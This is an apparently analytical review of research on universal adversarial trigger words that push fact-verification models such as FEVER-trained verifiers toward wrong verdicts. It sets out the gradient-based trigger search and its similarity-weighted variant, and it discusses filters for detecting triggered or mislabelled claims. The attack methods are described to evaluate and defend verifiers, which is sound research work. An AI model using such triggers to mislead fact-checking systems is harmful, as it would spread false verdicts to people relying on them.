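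The evidence for FEVER is less direct but consistent with this. Park and colleagues list the six bigrams with the highest LMI for refuted claims in a two-label version of the dataset, and three contain "only" ("is only", "only a" and "was only"). "Only" was also the most damaging trigger that Atanasova and colleagues found for supported claims. An annotator can make a true claim false by adding "only", for example by writing that an actor is only an actor, and enough annotators seem to have done this for the word to become a signal that a claim is refuted.

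Word counts explain triggers in tasks like FEVER's, where a model sorts pairs of texts under a few labels, but they don't explain every kind of trigger. Wallace and colleagues also attacked models that answer questions by picking out a span of text. For each question type, they built twenty triggers from the words most strongly associated with the answers. Even the best of these worked only slightly better than inserting the target answer alone, while the triggers found by gradient search worked much better.

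### Why SUPPORTS is hard to reach

Wallace and colleagues suspect that triggers rarely produce entailment because of how models use word overlap. In inference datasets, a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise is often entailed by it, and models learn to treat overlap as a sign of entailment. A trigger is the same word for every example, so it can't be tailored to each premise. If anything, it lowers the overlap by adding a word that the premise doesn't contain.

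This is a conjecture even for SNLI and more speculative for FEVER, but it is plausible there because a supported claim often keeps much of the wording of the Wikipedia sentence it came from. *CLIMATE-FEVER* (Diggelmann, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2020) tested a verifier trained on FEVER on climate claims collected from the internet. Its accuracy was 38.8%, compared with 77.7% on FEVER, and it had particular trouble recognising supported claims. A verifier that looks for the claim's wording in the evidence would be expected to have this trouble. But the claims were also longer and more complicated, and climate scientists sometimes accepted evidence with a slightly different number as support, so overlap is only one possible cause.

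The imbalance in FEVER's labels may be another explanation. About 55% of its training claims are SUPPORTS, so a verifier is already likely to predict that label, and a phrase can't add much. Claims containing "least one" or "person who" are SUPPORTS 90% of the time, but that multiplies the odds of SUPPORTS by only about 7. Claims containing "yet to" are REFUTES equally often, which multiplies the odds of REFUTES by about 35 because that label is much rarer.

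There may also be a logical reason unrelated to shortcuts. *FEVEROUS* (Aly, Guo and colleagues, 2021), a successor to FEVER, required evidence for every part of a supported claim, while one contradicted part was enough to refute a claim. Under a rule like that, adding a word can easily make a supported claim unsupported but will rarely make a refuted claim supported, so even a perfect verifier would be easier to move away from SUPPORTS than towards it. All three explanations could be true at once, and the existing experiments don't distinguish between them.

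### When reacting to a word is correct

A verifier has to react to "not", but it goes wrong when it treats the word as a sign of REFUTES regardless of the evidence. Schuster and colleagues give the example of a claim that the tennis player Simona Halep "failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until she won one in July 2019. In FEVER's training data, "failed to" appears with the REFUTES label 88% of the time. A verifier that followed the phrase and ignored the evidence would have been wrong about Halep until that July and right afterwards.

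A negative trigger can make a true claim false, so when it turns SUPPORTS into REFUTES, the new verdict may be correct. The effect on refuted claims is more telling. If the verifier understood that "nothing" or "none" can reverse a claim, adding those words should have turned REFUTES into SUPPORTS about as easily as SUPPORTS into REFUTES. Yet no trigger that Atanasova and colleagues found did much to turn REFUTES into SUPPORTS. The verifier seems to have learned to associate negative words with REFUTES rather than to work out how they change a claim's meaning. This evidence isn't conclusive, because many refuted claims already contain a negation, and a second one would make them hard for anyone to read.

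### Wording or world knowledge?

A claim-only model might also score well because it has learned relevant facts in training. A model that had learned much of Wikipedia, for example, could label the claim that Paris is in Germany as false without seeing any evidence. That would still be a problem when the task is to judge what the evidence implies, but it would have little to do with trigger words.

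To separate world knowledge from patterns in FEVER's claims, Schuster and colleagues trained two versions of InferSent, a smaller claim-only model. One started with GloVe embeddings, which carry some information about the world because they were computed from a very large collection of text. The other started with random numbers, so it could learn only from FEVER's claims. The GloVe version scored 57.3% and the random one 54.1%, so a model with no outside knowledge could achieve most of the gain over 33.3%.

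The experiment puts an upper limit on how much knowledge contributed to InferSent's score, but not to BERT's. BERT scored 4.4 points higher than the better InferSent version, and the difference could come from remembered facts or from better handling of language. The random version also doesn't completely isolate the effect of negations and other stock phrases, because it could learn facts about people and places that recur in the claims. Still, for a model from 2019, wording very probably contributed more than knowledge.

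### Datasets that give less away

The researchers who built later datasets knew about the problem and tried to avoid it. While building FEVEROUS, Aly and colleagues kept checking whether particular words were becoming associated with particular verdicts, and they found no strong association. Their claim-only BERT reached an accuracy of 0.58, only 2 points above the 0.56 from always choosing the most common label. On FEVER, the same kind of model beat guessing by 28 points.

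The comparison makes FEVEROUS look somewhat better than it should. FEVER's development set has equal numbers of each label, while 56% of all FEVEROUS claims are supported and only 5% are undecided. With labels this uneven, a model can pick up real hints about the rarer labels and still barely beat always guessing the most common one. Macro F1 would have shown this better than accuracy. Even so, a 2-point gap leaves much less room for a shortcut than a 28-point gap.

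Park and colleagues built their dataset FaVIQ from questions that people had typed into Google, instead of asking anyone to write false claims. They chose ambiguous questions with two answers and swapped the answers. For example, somebody who asks when a film was made might mean the year of filming (2000) or of release (2001). Swapping the years produces the claim that the film was released in 2000, which is false without needing a "not" and is a mistake real people might make. The phrases most typical of each label in FaVIQ include "on october" and "of the", and many of them occur under both labels.

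On FEVER with two labels, a claim-only model (BART, another pretrained language model) scored 79%, and adding retrieved passages raised this only to between 87% and 90%. On FaVIQ's claims from ambiguous questions, the claim-only model scored 51%, which is about chance. It scored 59% on a second part of FaVIQ, where the false answers came from a question-answering model, perhaps because that model's mistakes have their own pattern. Removing the hints also made the task much harder, and the best verifier trained on FaVIQ reached only 65% on the ambiguous part, even with evidence. If triggers work because of give-away words, a verifier trained on FaVIQ should be much harder to fool with a trigger, and checking this would test the explanation fairly directly.

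### Claim-only models on real-world claims

Claims that people made for their own reasons, not for a dataset, can also contain hints about the verdict. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) compared fact-checking models on four datasets, leaving out FEVER because it was too large for their computing budget. On all four, models given only the claim, without evidence, beat random guessing. They gained 6.5 points in macro F1 on SciFact, 13.7 on AVeriTeC (claims from fact-checking websites), 15.0 on Climate-FEVER and 26.7 on ClimateCheck (climate claims in the style of social media posts).

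On ClimateCheck, models that saw only the claim even beat systems that had evidence. Longformer, a language model trained on the dataset's claims, was right 61.8% of the time, and a simple word-counting classifier was right 60.2% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 language model not trained on the dataset, scored 53.9% from the claim alone but 34.5% when it was also given retrieved scientific abstracts. Two leading systems from a 2025 fact-checking competition did little better, scoring 37.0% and 39.7%.

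Usmanova and colleagues conclude that ClimateCheck contains exploitable links between wording and labels. They may be right, but two other factors could produce the same numbers.

One possible explanation is that the datasets repeat claims. If the same claim appears in both the training and the test data, a claim-only model can memorise the claim and its usual label without learning anything general about words. Usmanova and colleagues count 3,199 claims in ClimateCheck and 7,675 in Climate-FEVER. However, *NFDI4DS Shared Tasks for Scholarly Document Processing* (2025) reports 435 different claims in ClimateCheck, each matched with several abstracts, and Diggelmann and colleagues built Climate-FEVER's 7,675 claim-evidence pairs from 1,535 claims. Usmanova and colleagues did remove duplicates, but their high totals suggest that they were counting pairs. SciFact, which has about 1,400 separate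 claims, showed the smallest gain, which is also consistent with this explanation.

The other is world knowledge. Llama was not trained on ClimateCheck's training set, so it could not have learned the dataset's wording habits there. Without evidence, it still beat random guessing by 19 points, compared with 27 for Longformer. The gap is wider on macro F1, where Llama gained 12 points and Longformer 28. A good part of what looks like a leak in the wording may instead come from the models' familiarity with climate claims.

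Accuracy on claims alone, without evidence, was a reasonable measure of give-away wording when models had learned few facts, but newer models can also draw on facts from their training. Usmanova and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.8, a commercial model from Anthropic, on 63 claims from AVeriTeC. It got 81.0% right with no evidence, 87.3% with gold evidence and 38.1% with poorly retrieved evidence. The sample is small, but the model had no training on the task, so phrases like "did not" can hardly explain the 81.0%, which may partly reflect published fact-checks in its training data. For models with this much knowledge, only a test in which the same claim is sometimes supported and sometimes refuted, as in the symmetric set, can show whether the verdict depends on the evidence.

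## Does the trigger fool the model or change what the claim says?

Much of the success of the 2020 attack on a FEVER verifier probably came from words that changed the meaning of the claims. Atanasova and colleagues, who ran the attack, noted this problem and repeated the search with the added goal of keeping each edited claim close in meaning to the original. The new triggers were much less effective. When the aim was to turn SUPPORTS into REFUTES, F1 on supported claims averaged 0.702, compared with 0.060 with the original triggers. But some words with no negative meaning still lowered the score, so the verifier was making real errors too.

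### What "none" does to a claim

According to Atanasova and colleagues, adding "none" to a supported claim changes its meaning so that the evidence refutes it. REFUTES is then the correct verdict, and it is scored as an error only because the claim keeps its old label. If every trigger did this to every claim, a verifier with an F1 of 0.060 could be almost always right.

"None" may not have this effect, though. The evidence about the film *Bullitt* supports the claim "Philip D'Antoni produced Bullitt". Adding the trigger makes the claim "None Philip D'Antoni produced Bullitt", which isn't an English sentence. Readers might take it as a clumsy denial, ignore the first word as a typo, or refuse to label it. Atanasova and colleagues also complain that such claims are nonsensical. That complaint is fair, but it weakens their first, because it's hard to say what the correct verdict is when a claim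 has no clear meaning.

"Only", the most damaging trigger in the first search, often leaves a grammatical sentence, but its effect on the correct label depends on the claim. "Only Paris is the capital of France" is as true as the original, while "Only Tim Roth is an actor" is false. "Only Philip D'Antoni produced Bullitt" probably still counts as supported, since the evidence names no other producer, although a cautious FEVER annotator might choose NOT ENOUGH INFO. People would have to relabel the edited claims one by one to establish how many changed verdicts were errors. Atanasova and colleagues report no such relabelling for claims with a word added in front, and rely on a computed similarity score instead.

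Wallace and colleagues barred sentiment words from their film-review triggers to avoid a version of this problem, since getting a positive verdict on a negative review proves little if "amazing" has been added to the front. They report no such ban for natural language inference, where their search found "nobody" and "never". Barring negations would have been easy but incomplete, because it would still have allowed "only", which can also change what a claim says.

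### Counting only the fair attacks

Another way to deal with the objection is to let the attack make bad edits and then mark it down for them. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, in *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems*, proposed a score called potency for this purpose:

potency = share of correct claims × average of (1 − system's score)

A claim counts as correct if it is grammatical, has the right label and meets FEVER's other requirements. To estimate the share of correct claims, checkers read about 100 claims from each attack without knowing which attack had produced them. The second factor is the usual measure of damage, averaged over six fact-checking systems. These systems had to find their own evidence, and scored only if both the evidence and the verdict were right.

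The correction reversed part of the ranking. One attack replaced nouns and adjectives with related words from a dictionary database, then translated the claim into another language and back. It did the most damage, 65.64%, but only 34% of its claims were correct, which left a potency of 22.32%. Unmodified FEVER claims had a higher potency, 43.46%, because 97% of them were correct and the systems still made many mistakes on them.

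The most potent attack, at 56.53%, used 61 rewriting rules that Thorne and colleagues wrote by hand. More than half of the rules are designed to negate the claim and change the label to match. For example, one rewritten claim is that *Bullitt* is not a film directed by D'Antoni, and its correct label is SUPPORTS. An edit that changes the meaning doesn't invalidate the experiment if the experimenter also changes the label. Relabelling is harder with trigger words, because it is unclear what label "None Philip D'Antoni produced Bullitt" should have.

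None of these attacks used trigger words, so the percentages don't apply to triggers. The formula still shows how much the missing relabelling could affect a trigger's potency. A trigger that cuts F1 to 0.014 would have a potency of about 99% if every edited claim kept its label, and about 33% if only a third did.

### Adding similarity to the search

Atanasova and colleagues tried to avoid bad edits during the search itself. They added a second model, a large version of RoBERTa that rates how close two sentences are in meaning. It was trained on a benchmark from *SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017), in which people rated pairs of sentences from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the sentences are completely equivalent, a 4 that they differ only in unimportant details, a 3 that some important information differs or is missing, and a 0 that they have nothing in common.

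The search now has two losses to reduce. The first is the verdict loss from the original search. The second falls as the similarity model's rating of the original claim against the edited one approaches 5. Each model has its own embeddings and its own gradient, and the search adds the two estimates together:

score(*w*) = 0.6 × (*e*(*w*) − *e*(*t*)) · *g* + 0.4 × (*o*(*w*) − *o*(*t*)) · *h*

The first half applies the earlier formula to the verifier. In the second half, *o* is the similarity model's embeddings and *h* is the gradient of the similarity loss. As before, the method picks the candidate with the lowest score. The main text leaves the weights out of the formula, but the appendix gives them and adds that both losses are first scaled to between 0 and 1.

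In an invented example, two words compete to replace the current trigger.

| Candidate | Estimated change in verdict loss | Estimated change in similarity loss | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | −1.3 | +1.2 | −0.78 + 0.48 = −0.30 |
| Second word | −0.8 | +0.1 | −0.48 + 0.04 = −0.44 |

The original search would select the first word because it is better at changing the verdict. The combined search selects the second, which is nearly as good and hardly affects the claim's meaning.

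When the verdict and similarity had equal weight, the search tended to keep its starting word through every round, probably because nearly any real word lowers the similarity score by more than it improves the verdict score. Atanasova and colleagues therefore gave the verdict more weight and started the search from RoBERTa's placeholder for a hidden word instead of the word "a". Using two models increased the search time from 29 minutes to about 169.

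The formula penalises changes in meaning but sets no limit on them, so the search can still choose a word that shifts the model's verdict strongly enough, however much it changes the claim. No step of the search checks whether the claim's original label is still correct.

The paper's abstract and introduction describe a different second model, a natural language inference model whose entailment loss the search minimises. The method section, the formula and the results all use similarity, so the abstract is very probably mistaken. Using entailment would have answered the objection better. If the evidence entails the original claim, and the original claim entails the edited one, then the evidence also entails the edited one and the label is still SUPPORTS. For refuted claims, the edited claim would have to entail the original instead. High similarity doesn't guarantee entailment in either direction.

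If the search had used an inference model that reacted to "nobody" as the models of Wallace and colleagues did, it would have rejected that word, but partly for the wrong reason. It might also have rejected harmless words that had the same effect on the model.

### How much of the attack is left

Adding the similarity goal raised the average similarity for five of the six attacks and made all six weaker. In the table, "old" is the search for a changed verdict alone and "new" is the combined search. All figures are averages over the ten best triggers.

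| Correct → wanted verdict | F1, new search | F1 lost, old | F1 lost, new | Similarity, old | Similarity, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUPPORTS → REFUTES | 0.702 | 0.878 | 0.236 | 4.27 | 4.63 |
| SUPPORTS → NOT ENOUGH INFO | 0.717 | 0.327 | 0.221 | 4.50 | 4.72 |
| REFUTES → SUPPORTS | 0.778 | 0.097 | 0.068 | 4.74 | 4.81 |
| REFUTES → NOT ENOUGH INFO | 0.779 | 0.131 | 0.067 | 4.80 | 4.86 |
| NOT ENOUGH INFO → REFUTES | 0.780 | 0.132 | 0.037 | 4.38 | 4.89 |
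| NOT ENOUGH INFO → SUPPORTS | 0.821 | 0.024 | −0.004 | 4.83 | 4.80 |
| All (macro F1) | 0.763 | 0.264 | 0.103 | 4.59 | 4.79 |

The attack that makes true claims look false became 73% less effective. Over all six attacks, the loss in macro F1 shrank by about 61%, from 0.264 to 0.103. The triggers meant to push undecided claims towards SUPPORTS now failed completely, and the verifier did very slightly better with them than without them.

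Taken at face value, these figures suggest that changed meaning accounts for well over half of the first attack's success, and for nearly three quarters when the attack pushes supported claims towards REFUTES. Atanasova and colleagues hypothesise only that the best triggers succeeded partly because they flipped the claim's meaning. Their caution is justified, because their own list of triggers shows that the new search missed some very strong ones.

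| Trigger for SUPPORTS → REFUTES | Search | F1 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| only | old | 0.014 | 4.63 |
| nothing | old | 0.017 | 4.29 |
| never | new | 0.048 | 4.27 |
| every | new | 0.637 | 4.61 |
| didn | new | 0.719 | 4.99 |

"Never" was the most damaging trigger that the new search found. "Only" does more damage and has a higher similarity score, so it is better on both of the things the search was meant to reward. "Nothing" also beats "never" on both, by a small margin. The new search therefore seems to have missed "only" rather than rejected it for changing the meaning too much. This may be because the search began from a different starting point or because the gradient is only a rough guide to distant words.

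For undecided claims aimed at REFUTES, however, the new search found a more damaging trigger than the old one. Its trigger, "only", brought F1 down to 0.562, while the old search's best, "Only" with a capital letter, brought it down to 0.624. A search with an extra goal shouldn't be able to beat one that aims at the verdict alone, unless both are missing good candidates. Some of the difference between 0.060 and 0.702 is therefore probably due to luck in the search rather than meaning. But some of the surviving triggers still change the meaning, which makes the remaining damage look larger than it should. These two errors work in opposite directions, and the published figures don't show which is bigger.

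The word "never" also accounts for much of the remaining drop from 0.938 with no trigger to the average of 0.702. The other nine triggers average about 0.78.

The best evidence of real errors comes from words that could hardly be read as changing the claim. The new search found that "investors" could change the model's verdict from supported to undecided. "Investors Philip D'Antoni produced Bullitt" is odd, but it isn't a denial, and most readers would guess that the first word was left there by accident. Adding "investors" lowered F1 on supported claims to 0.696. "Every", which isn't a negation either, had a somewhat larger effect. A verifier that compared the claim with the evidence as a person does should handle a stray noun. This one often failed to, although it did far better than with "only" or "never".

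"Always" lowered F1 further, to 0.299, with a similarity of 4.77, but this result is harder to interpret because the word can make a claim stronger than the evidence justifies. NOT ENOUGH INFO would then be a reasonable answer.

Among the three best triggers for each of the six attacks, the old search produced eight negation words out of 18. The new search produced one according to the paper's main text and two according to its appendix. The new search's list contains "never" and "didn", a fragment RoBERTa's tokenizer makes from "didn't", so the two counts may differ over whether the fragment is a negation. The fall from eight is large either way, but neither count includes "only", which is on both searches' lists.

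Atanasova and colleagues also computed perplexity to measure how well the new claims read, since similarity doesn't measure this. Perplexity is low when a language model can easily predict a text. It averaged 11.92 for the original claims, 12.96 with triggers from the old search and 12.97 with triggers from the new one. These differences are tiny compared with the variation between claims, so the similarity goal didn't improve fluency. They also suggest that perplexity is a poor test of whether one word at the front makes a sentence nonsensical.

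### Similar sentences can need opposite verdicts

When "never" is added to a claim, the model gives the new claim and the original a similarity score of 4.27. On the scale that human raters used, a score between 4 and 5 would mean that the two claims differ at most in unimportant details, yet "never" is one of the clearest ways to deny something in English. The model's scores run a little high, since it gives two identical claims about 5.14, above the official maximum of 5. Even compared with that score, adding "never" lowers the similarity by less than one point.

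Cer and colleagues had already found that similarity systems handle negation badly. One of their test pairs describes a girl in water "without goggles or a swimming cap" and a girl in water with both. Human raters gave the pair 3.0. Four of the five leading systems gave it between 4.0 and 4.8, and the fifth gave it 0.1. Word order caused similar problems. Another pair describes a man carrying a canoe with a dog and a dog carrying a man in a canoe. Human raters gave it 1.8, while the systems gave it between 3.2 and 5.0. FEVER has many claims about who directed or wrote what and who married whom, and swapping two names in these can make a true claim false.

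Those systems date from 2017, and RoBERTa is a later and better model. But a better model would solve only part of the problem, because human raters gave the two descriptions of the girl a score of 3.0. If both described the same girl at the same moment, they would contradict each other, and evidence that supported one would refute the other. The score wasn't a mistake, because the raters were judging how much meaning the sentences share, and a girl in water with goggles shares a good deal with a girl in water without them. *One Model to Rule them all* (2017), a doctoral thesis on language processing, argues more generally that a single similarity score leaves out features such as negation, so similarity and entailment complement each other.

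A similarity score can also be too strict. A loose paraphrase may score low even though the evidence supports it as well as it supports the original. Adding similarity to the search therefore makes triggers less likely to change a claim's correct label, but it doesn't rule this out, and it also excludes some triggers that leave the label unchanged.

### Letting a language model write the claim

Since adding a word to the front of a claim rarely makes a good sentence, Atanasova and colleagues also tried writing new claims around the triggers. They used the small version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and trained a separate copy further on FEVER for each of the three labels.

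Each training example consisted of five words, followed by the evidence and then the claim. One of the words came from the claim and the other four were random words from the vocabulary, so GPT-2 learned to pick the one that fits the evidence and ignore the rest. To produce an attack, Atanasova and colleagues replaced the words with five triggers, added a piece of evidence and had GPT-2 write the claim.

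They then kept only the claims that contained at least one of the triggers and that a natural language inference model classified as having the intended relation to the evidence. The model was trained on photo captions from SNLI, which are very different from encyclopedia sentences about the KGB or the Nobel Prize. A single word can also mislead this kind of model, so it may fail to remove some claims that it should.

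This method starts from the evidence and tries to write a new claim with a chosen label, rather than trying to preserve the meaning of an existing claim as the first method does. The trigger can appear anywhere in the sentence, and a negation is acceptable as long as the label accounts for it.

One published example shows a clear error by the verifier. The evidence is "Cyprus is a major tourist destination in the Mediterranean." The triggers were "foreign", "biggest", "major", "every" and "friends". GPT-2 used only "major" and wrote the claim "Cyprus is a major tourist destination." The correct label is SUPPORTS, since the evidence contains the whole claim word for word, but the verifier got it wrong. The example doesn't prove that "major" caused the error, because the paper doesn't give the verdict on the same claim without that word.

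Another example is much more doubtful. According to the evidence, Danny Kallis and Jim Geoghan created the sitcom *The Suite Life of Zack & Cody*. Given "someone" as one of its triggers, GPT-2 generated the claim that the show's creator was someone who "never had the chance to work in television". The claim is labelled NOT ENOUGH INFO, and the paper lists it among the verifier's mistakes. But creating a television sitcom is working in television, so many readers would call the claim refuted. The paper doesn't report the verifier's verdict. If it was REFUTES, the verifier was arguably right and the label wrong, which is the same problem the generator was supposed to solve.

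The diagram that introduces the method has a similar weakness. Its evidence links dissociative disorders to disruptions in memory caused by trauma, but the generated claim, which is meant to be supported, links them to disrupted brain activity during trauma. The evidence doesn't mention brain activity, and a disruption caused by trauma need not occur during it.

Some of the claims are grammatical but make little sense. GPT-2 was given the trigger "against" and evidence that Uganda is in the African Great Lakes region, and it produced the claim that Uganda is against that region. The intended label is REFUTES, although the claim's meaning is unclear.

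### What people and the verifier made of the new claims

Atanasova and colleagues generated 156 claims with triggers from the old search and 156 with triggers from the new one. Two people rated each claim's quality from 1 to 5 and labelled it without relying on the intended label.

| | Triggers from old search | Triggers from new search |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality, out of 5 | 4.33 | 4.63 |
| Match between intended and human label (macro F1) | 0.566 | 0.607 |
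| Verifier's macro F1 | 0.534 | 0.635 |

The claims were mostly well written, and triggers from the new search produced slightly better ones. The intended labels were much less reliable. Random labels would score about 0.33, and even with the better triggers, the generator and its filter scored less than halfway between that and a perfect match.

The number of claims under each label supports this. Atanasova and colleagues meant to produce 52 claims per label in each set. The results instead list 39 SUPPORTS, 32 REFUTES and 85 NOT ENOUGH INFO claims for the old triggers, and 67, 28 and 61 for the new ones. The paper doesn't explain the change, but the most likely reason is that these are the human labels. In that case, at least 33 claims in the first set and 24 in the second received a different label from the one intended.

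If the verifier's scores also rest on the human labels, as those numbers suggest, they are better evidence that triggers fool the model than the scores for claims with trigger words added in front. The verifier scored 0.866 on ordinary FEVER claims and 0.635 on claims written around the new triggers, after people had reviewed every claim. A change in what the claims say could not explain the whole drop, because the human labels would already reflect it.

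However, the two annotators often disagreed about the correct labels. Their agreement was 0.38 on Krippendorff's alpha, compared with 0.68 on a similar measure for FEVER's own annotators. They agreed somewhat more on quality, at 0.54. A third, expert annotator settled the contested cases. Atanasova's doctoral thesis, *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (2022), reports agreement of 0.81 for a different task, in which people judged whether evidence with a piece removed was still enough to check a claim. Those annotators had first completed training and a qualification test. The measures and tasks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but 0.38 is low. When two annotators disagree about a claim's label, a verifier's disagreement with the third is weak evidence that the verifier is wrong. Some of the fall from 0.866 to 0.635 must come from such claims.

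One of the paper's figures for the fall in performance is wrong. The paper reports that the verifier does 38.4% worse on the first set of claims and 23.8% worse on the second. The first figure roughly matches the fall in F1 from 0.866 to 0.534, but the fall from 0.866 to 0.635 on the second set is 26.7%, or 23.1 points in absolute terms. The 23.8% figure appears in both the introduction and the results, and Atanasova reprints it in her thesis. The F1 scores are safer to rely on because each one matches the average of the scores for the three labels.

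Atanasova and colleagues also compared their generated claims with adversarial claims from a FEVER competition, whose organisers had selected claims that were grammatical and correctly labelled. They report a macro F1 score of 0.600 on the generated claims and 0.644 on the competition claims, but then say that the competition claims did more damage. A lower score means more damage, so either the scores or the conclusion must be the wrong way round. Neither score matches the 0.534 or 0.635 reported for the generated claims elsewhere. At most, the comparison supports the conclusion that the two kinds of claim are about equally hard for the verifier.

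It is also unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the trigger words. Unlike ordinary FEVER claims, the generated claims were written by a language model and selected by a filter, and some are vague or odd in ways that human-written claims seldom are. The experiment has no comparison set in which GPT-2 received five ordinary words instead of five triggers. If the verifier also scored about 0.63 on such claims, the triggers would have added nothing to the difficulty. The verifier did worse on the set made with the stronger triggers from the old search, which suggests that the triggers matter. But this is weak evidence, because that set was also lower in quality and had many more undecided claims, and each of the two sets has only 156 claims.

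## How well do filters remove mislabelled examples and triggered claims?

Before a test or training run, a filter can remove constructed claims whose labels are no longer right. Automatic filters for this job tend either to leave wrong labels in the data or to throw away many good claims, so people still have to check at least a sample. In a live system, a filter can try to catch triggered claims as they arrive. The best-tested detector for this use caught over 85% of triggers in most tests, but later attacks got around it, and its original tests did not include claims paired with evidence.

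### How a leaky filter distorts a test

In a hypothetical example, researchers add words to 1,000 claims, and 600 keep their correct label. A filter passes 90% of these 600 and 40% of the other 400.

| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old label still right | 600 | 540 |
| Old label now wrong | 400 | 160 |
| Total | 1,000 | 700 |

The filter cuts the share of wrong labels from 40% to 23%, which is still too many for a reliable test. A verifier that judged all 700 claims correctly would score only 77%, because its answers on the 160 mislabelled claims would count as errors.

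Suppose an imperfect verifier chooses between only two labels. Graded against correct labels, it is right on 90% of ordinary claims and 80% of edited ones, so the added words actually lower its accuracy by 10 points. Graded against the old labels, it is marked right on 432 of the 540 correctly labelled edited claims and on 32 of the 160 mislabelled ones, where its mistake happens to match the outdated label. It therefore scores 464 out of 700, or 66%, an apparent drop of 24 points. Without the filter, the apparent drop would have been 34 points.

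The test can rank verifiers in the wrong order. A verifier that ignored the added words would repeat its earlier verdicts and score about 90%, well above the perfect verifier.

Wrong labels do the most harm in training when they follow a pattern, as they do here. If an edit adds "never" to a supported claim and the label stays SUPPORTS, the example trains the verifier to ignore "never". Suppose 200 of the 700 claims contain this word and 150 of those are mislabelled. The overall error rate is still 23%, but three quarters of the examples with "never" train the verifier to misread the word.

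The error rate also depends on the attack. If only 300 of the 1,000 claims had kept their label, as might happen with a trigger like "nothing", the same filter would pass 270 good claims and 280 bad ones. The error rate after filtering one dataset therefore doesn't apply to another.

### What each kind of filter misses

A similarity threshold is the easiest filter to apply, but it lets negations through. The model that Atanasova and colleagues used rated claims with and without "never" as close in meaning. In *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY*, Le, Park and Lee (2020) applied a threshold to film reviews with two-word triggers, which had cut a classifier's accuracy to below 3%. Removing the least similar examples raised accuracy to only 28% to 30%, so most of the attacks still worked. The experiment doesn't show how many of the remaining reviews still deserved their original label.

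Similarity thresholds also reject claims whose labels are still correct. Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems*, had a language model rewrite FEVER and FEVEROUS claims with propaganda techniques such as slogans and appeals to authority. One false claim, rewritten as a slogan about handing over the baton, was still false but scored only 0.45 on BERTScore, a common similarity measure. The team therefore decided against a similarity filter.

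A stricter rule uses an NLI model to check that the original and edited claims entail each other. In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined this rule with a similarity threshold when searching for claims that mislead fact-checking systems that use web search. They found the combination too strict for the final count, because an edit can lower both scores without changing the fact at issue. For that count, they lowered the threshold, required only that the two claims not contradict each other, and had people check the claims that had failed the strict version. The human check matters because the looser rule alone would pass "The bridge secretly opened in 1932", which doesn't contradict the original but adds a detail that the evidence may not support.

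Large language models can also filter claims. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) used one to screen edited versions of fact-checked claims. Three annotators confirmed every edit the model passed, but the model passed only 56% of the valid edits. In the invented case, a filter like this would keep about 334 of the 600 good claims and none of the bad ones. That would suit training data, because researchers can build more claims. Using it on test data is riskier, because the discarded claims may be the unusual ones most likely to fool a verifier.

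*UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, found that a language-model filter let through somewhat more mislabelled examples. A human reviewer checked 50 edited NLI examples that the filter had accepted, and 45 had kept their label. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. The other five had shifted subtly from entailment or contradiction to neutral. The equivalent in fact-checking is a claim whose correct label has become NOT ENOUGH INFO, which is the likely effect of a trigger such as "always".

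An automatic check may also be much more accurate on one label than another. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) had two annotators review 300 claims that software had already labelled. Where the annotators agreed with each other, they confirmed 97% of the "supported" labels from a tool called VeriScore, but only 65% of the "unsupported" ones. A filter built on VeriScore would be fairly safe for claims meant to be supported and poor for the rest. A second method, which used Wikipedia, was more balanced, with 76% of its "supported" labels and 78% of its "unsupported" labels confirmed.

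### What human checkers can do

People can check directly whether an edited claim keeps its label by reading it with its evidence and choosing a label themselves. In a study by Leite and colleagues, an annotator did this for 690 rewritten claims, 30 for each of 23 propaganda techniques. The annotator did not see the original claims, so they could not influence the choice. Repetition preserved the label in 97% of cases, but appeals to fear did so in only 7%, because most of those claims became impossible to verify.

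They dropped the eight techniques that preserved the label in 80% of cases or fewer. Among the other 15, 90.2% of the sampled claims kept their label, 8.2% became unverifiable and 1.6% flipped. With only 30 claims per technique, the judgement on a single claim can determine whether a technique is kept. Only one annotator judged each claim, so the rate of disagreement between annotators is unknown.

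The same approach would suit trigger words, because each word is added to many claims. Checkers could read 30 or 50 claims for each trigger and drop the words that often change the label. This would probably remove "nothing" and keep "investors". It would work less well for "only", which changes the label of some claims but not others.

Even if only 10% of rewrites change a claim's label, the effect can matter a great deal when the attacker chooses which rewrite to use. Leite and colleagues simulated an attacker who tries all 15 techniques on a claim and keeps the rewrite that misleads the verifier most. Accuracy on FEVER fell to between 13% and 16%, even with gold evidence. But such an attacker will tend to pick rewrites whose label has changed. If each rewrite had a 9.8% chance of losing its label, independently of the others, 79% of claims would have at least one such rewrite among their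 15. Most of these rewrites would be unverifiable, and the verifiers could answer only true or false. When the technique was chosen at random, accuracy dropped by up to 17.9 points. This result is more trustworthy because changed labels could account for at most about 10 of those points.

Human checking is also slow. In *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), annotators took about four minutes per example. At that speed, two people who each check the same 1,000 claims would need about 133 hours in total. FEVER's short claims should take less time to check than the long documents in that study.

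### When the filter shares the verifier's habits

An NLI filter is most likely to fail on the same trigger words that mislead the verifier. Many NLI models learned to associate "nobody" with contradiction, and verifiers trained on FEVER seem to have learned a similar association between negative words and REFUTES. If the filter shares the verifier's bias, it is not an independent check, and the verifier will look more robust than it is.

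A filter that shares the verifier's bias can hide the verifier's mistakes in two ways. First, it can discard claims that the verifier gets wrong. Suppose an added word leaves a supported claim supported, but the verifier answers REFUTES. The filter also wrongly finds a contradiction and discards the claim, so the test never includes it. Second, the filter can keep mislabelled claims. Suppose a claim generated to be refuted contains "nobody" but agrees with the evidence. The filter wrongly finds a contradiction and keeps the claim with its REFUTES label. When the verifier also answers REFUTES, the test counts the wrong answer as correct. If the same claim goes into the training data, it strengthens the link between "nobody" and REFUTES.

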